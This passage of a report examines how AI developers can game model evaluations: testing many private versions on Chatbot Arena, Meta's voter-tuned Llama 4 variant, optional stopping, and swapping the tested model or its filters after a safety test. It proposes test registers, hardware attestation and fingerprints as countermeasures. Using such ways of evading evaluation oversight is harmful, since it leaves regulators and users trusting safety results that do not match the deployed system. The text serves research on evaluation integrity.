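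Developers can also learn what a test contains by running it privately. When Singh and colleagues trained a model partly on data from the Arena, its win rate on a related benchmark rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent. LMArena objected that this benchmark uses 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so the result may not apply to the Arena. A regulator that reuses fixed questions probably faces a greater risk, since a developer able to run the test repeatedly could learn them.

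LMArena first defended its policy by saying it published only the score of the model a developer released. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, found this reply disappointing. A developer with 27 versions on the site can wait for the scores before deciding which one to release.

LMArena then said it would make explicit that any developer could test several versions. It would also mark a score as "provisional" if the developer had tested more than ten versions at once, and keep the label until the released model had collected 2,000 new votes. Singh and colleagues had asked for more, including the permanent publication of every score and a limit of perhaps three private versions at a time. Under LMArena's plan, a developer can test ten versions at once without its score being labelled, and the scores of unreleased versions stay private.

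### The Llama 4 that ranked second

In April 2025 an "experimental chat version" of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick ranked second on the Arena. This version gave longer answers with more formatting and emoticons. Meta's standard release later ranked 32nd, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). The Decoder cautions that neighbouring models often have very similar scores, so a large fall in rank can exaggerate the difference in quality.

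Meta had acknowledged that the version was experimental. LMArena, quoted by Willison (2025), complained that Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customised the model to appeal to human voters. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the contests so that people could judge for themselves, and added the standard version to the leaderboard.

Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports that LeCun was leaving Meta and criticised it harshly in the same interview, but his account matches what LMArena had found. Meta denied a separate allegation that it had trained Llama 4 on test questions.

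Meta entered a version of its model designed to please voters in Chatbot Arena and released a different one under nearly the same name. This is stronger evidence of selection than OpenAI's early copy of o1, which the government testers knew was unfinished.

### What trial registers changed in medicine

Medical researchers can also make many attempts and report the best. A trial of a heart drug might measure deaths, heart attacks, strokes and blood pressure. If the researchers choose their main outcome after seeing the results, they have several chances to find a benefit.

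A public register makes selective reporting easier to detect. Researchers enter the trial's purpose, design and main outcome, and readers can later compare that entry with the published paper. The American register, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened in 2000. Leading medical journals later announced that they would publish a trial begun after 1 July 2005 only if the researchers had registered it before enrolling the first participant.

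*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) compared 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57 per cent) found a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with two of the 25 (8 per cent) published from 2000 onwards. Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publication and none of the earlier ones.

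Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other heart-related outcome. If researchers had been free to choose their main outcome after the trial, between 48 and 56 per cent of the trials could have reported success, depending on whether the two trials that succeeded on their main outcome are among the 12. That is close to the earlier figure of 57 per cent.

Kaplan and Irvin do not claim that registration caused the decline. With so few trials, the true success rates are uncertain, perhaps 37 to 75 per cent for the earlier period and 1 to 26 per cent for the later one. Ordinary heart care had also improved, making it harder for a new treatment to show an extra benefit, and the institute had become more closely involved in running its trials. Kaplan and Irvin found little support for another explanation, that later trials compared drugs with stronger alternatives, because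 about 60 per cent of trials in each period used placebos.

Eighteen of the 25 later trials received their first funding before 2000, so many of the researchers probably registered after their trials had begun. The comparison is therefore a better test of registration before publication than of registration before a trial starts.

Larger comparisons have found weaker effects. *Association between trial registration and treatment effect estimates* (Dechartres, Ravaud and colleagues, 2016) found that trials not registered in advance tended to report larger benefits, but the difference could have been due to chance. *Association Between Trial Registration and Positive Study Findings* (Odutayo, Emdin and colleagues, 2017) found little evidence that registered trials reported fewer positive results than unregistered ones. Registration may therefore explain only part of the fall that Kaplan and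 Irvin observed.

Researchers can also ignore what they registered. The review *Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials* cites a 2024 study that found selective reporting in 72 of 82 registered trials. Researchers tended to leave out outcomes with negative findings and add outcomes with positive ones. Registration did not prevent this, but it allowed others to detect it.

*Analysis of non-prospective trial registration in clinical trials submitted to The BMJ* (Blanco, Loder and colleagues, 2026) found that, of 72 authors who had registered late and answered a question about it, 60 wrongly stated that they had registered in advance. Most of the trials without proper advance registration later appeared in other journals, many of which also claimed to require it.

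Enforcement is weak after a trial too. American law requires many sponsors to file their results within a year of finishing, but 29.6 per cent of the studies that very probably fall under the rule have no results on file (FDA, 2026). In March 2026 the agency sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers. It can fine them up to $10,000 a day but has not done so in the past five years, according to RAPS's *FDA nudges sponsors, researchers to publish trial results*.

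### What a register of AI tests would contain

A regulator could ask AI developers to register any safety test whose result they want the regulator to consider. The entries would stay confidential, which removes one of the main objections to a public register.

| Entry | When the developer files it | What it makes harder |
|---|---|---|
| Exact model version and safeguards | Before the test | Testing one version and releasing another |
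| Planned tests and scoring rules | Before the test | Choosing the most flattering test or score afterwards |
| Number of runs | Before the test | Reporting the best of many runs as if it were the only one |
| Stopping rule | Before the test | Ending the test as soon as the result looks good |
| Results that would change the conclusion | Before the test | Explaining away a bad result |
| All results, including abandoned runs | By a fixed date afterwards | Withholding failures |

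A regulator can correct for repeated tests only if it knows how many there were, as the earlier example of a dangerous system with five chances to pass showed.

A stopping rule matters for a similar reason. Suppose a model passes if it gives harmful answers to at most 5 per cent of test prompts, and its true rate is 10 per cent. If the developer commits to 200 prompts, the model has less than a 1 per cent chance of passing. If the developer can stop after 20 prompts when the result is good, the chance is at least 39 per cent. The developer can also continue after a bad start and stop later if the score improves.

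Parts of this scheme already exist. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological dangers, requires developers to state what evidence would have changed their conclusion. For full credit, they must also say whether they registered this in advance, either publicly or with a credible third party.

Researchers can register a test before the model exists. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) describes a study whose researchers tried 11 configurations on 14 existing models, then registered their final method on 25 March 2026. They committed to testing later models from four named developers, and went on to test six such models. They could not have tuned the method to those models' answers, because the models were not yet available when they registered it. A regulator could also agree with a developer on the tests for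 its next model before training ends.

### What a register would miss

A developer could run a test informally, see the result and then register the same test as if it were new. This would be easier to hide than starting a medical trial before registering it, because a trial involves patients, doctors and dated consent forms, while an AI test may need only a few engineers and some computer time.

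Regulators can reduce this problem by using questions the developer has not seen, as the American government's classified hacking benchmark is meant to do. They can also compare the register with computer logs, ideally ones kept by an outside cloud provider, since a developer could edit its own. Yang and Chen recommend that leaderboards ask for the number of versions a developer tried and a record of how it chose them before seeing any scores. They warn that a declared number does not prove the developer followed the rules.

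A register can't show whether anyone chose the right tests, and neither can rechecking an auditor's work. Officials would still have to review the developer's plan and add tests of their own.

Registering every small experiment would create a lot of work, so the regulator could require advance registration only for tests that developers cite as evidence of safety and ask for a simple list of the rest. Engineers could still explore freely, but they could not present a lucky result from an unregistered test as a planned one. The regulator would need a separate rule requiring developers to report serious faults found in informal tests, because they could otherwise keep a fault out of the register by never citing the test.

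The regulator would also have to enforce the deadlines. It could refuse to consider unregistered results, much as The BMJ rejects trials registered late. But a developer might then take them to a more lenient authority, just as other journals published rejected trials.

### Checking that the tested model is the released one

A complete register is of little use if the developer releases a different model from the one tested. The simplest check is a cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, which is a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file. Changing even one of the billions of numbers in a model's weights produces a different string, and building a different file with the same string is not practical. If the Arena had required a fingerprint of the Llama 4 version it ranked, anyone could have checked it against the weights Meta published.

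Most leading developers keep their weights secret, so outsiders cannot calculate the fingerprint. A developer could send the regulator the fingerprint of the tested model and run a different model for its customers. To detect this, the regulator needs evidence from the computers that serve those customers.

Some processors can provide it through a trusted execution environment, a sealed area that even the computer's operating system cannot read. As *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) explains, the hardware calculates a fingerprint of the code and data loaded into this area. It then signs a report with a key that the chip's manufacturer vouches for. A tester can check the signature remotely without seeing the weights.

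Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, propose using this hardware for safety tests. The developer loads its model into the sealed area and the auditor loads the test, so neither has to reveal its material to the other. The hardware runs the test and signs the result, which goes into a public registry. Users can later check that they are using the model that passed.

The technology is not quite ready for this. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimated that matching models across training, testing and release was one to four years away, and said it was unclear whether existing AI chips could be made secure enough. Google and Amazon sell sealed computing to their cloud customers, but *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that neither offers it through its main service for using AI models. A signed report does not protect against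 a developer that controls the whole system producing it, according to *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026). That paper also discusses fingerprinting a model's behaviour from outside. Testers could ask the tested and released models the same questions and compare the answers, but this could miss a small change.

An AI product can change in important ways even if its weights still match the tested version exactly. The product also has a system prompt (standing instructions that the developer adds to every conversation), filters that block some questions or answers, and tools such as web search. These are usually separate from the weights. A developer could switch off the biology filter the day after the test, or let the model run programs on the internet, without changing the fingerprint of the weights.

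A mismatch can also have an innocent explanation. Developers often compress a model to make it cheaper to run, which changes the fingerprint but may hardly affect the model's answers. A version with reduced safeguards may also have different weights, if the developer built refusals into the released model through training. Testers then need the fingerprints of both versions and an account of how the developer made one from the other.

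The developer could instead register a fingerprint of the whole product, including the prompt, filters and list of tools. *Referential Security* describes signed reports that cover the serving configuration as well as the weights. But developers may change their filters often, sometimes to block a new jailbreak, and requiring a full retest each time would delay urgent fixes. A dated log of changes would let developers make these fixes at once, while the regulator decided which changes needed another test. The log would still not record changes outside the developer's systems, such as new material the model finds through web search.
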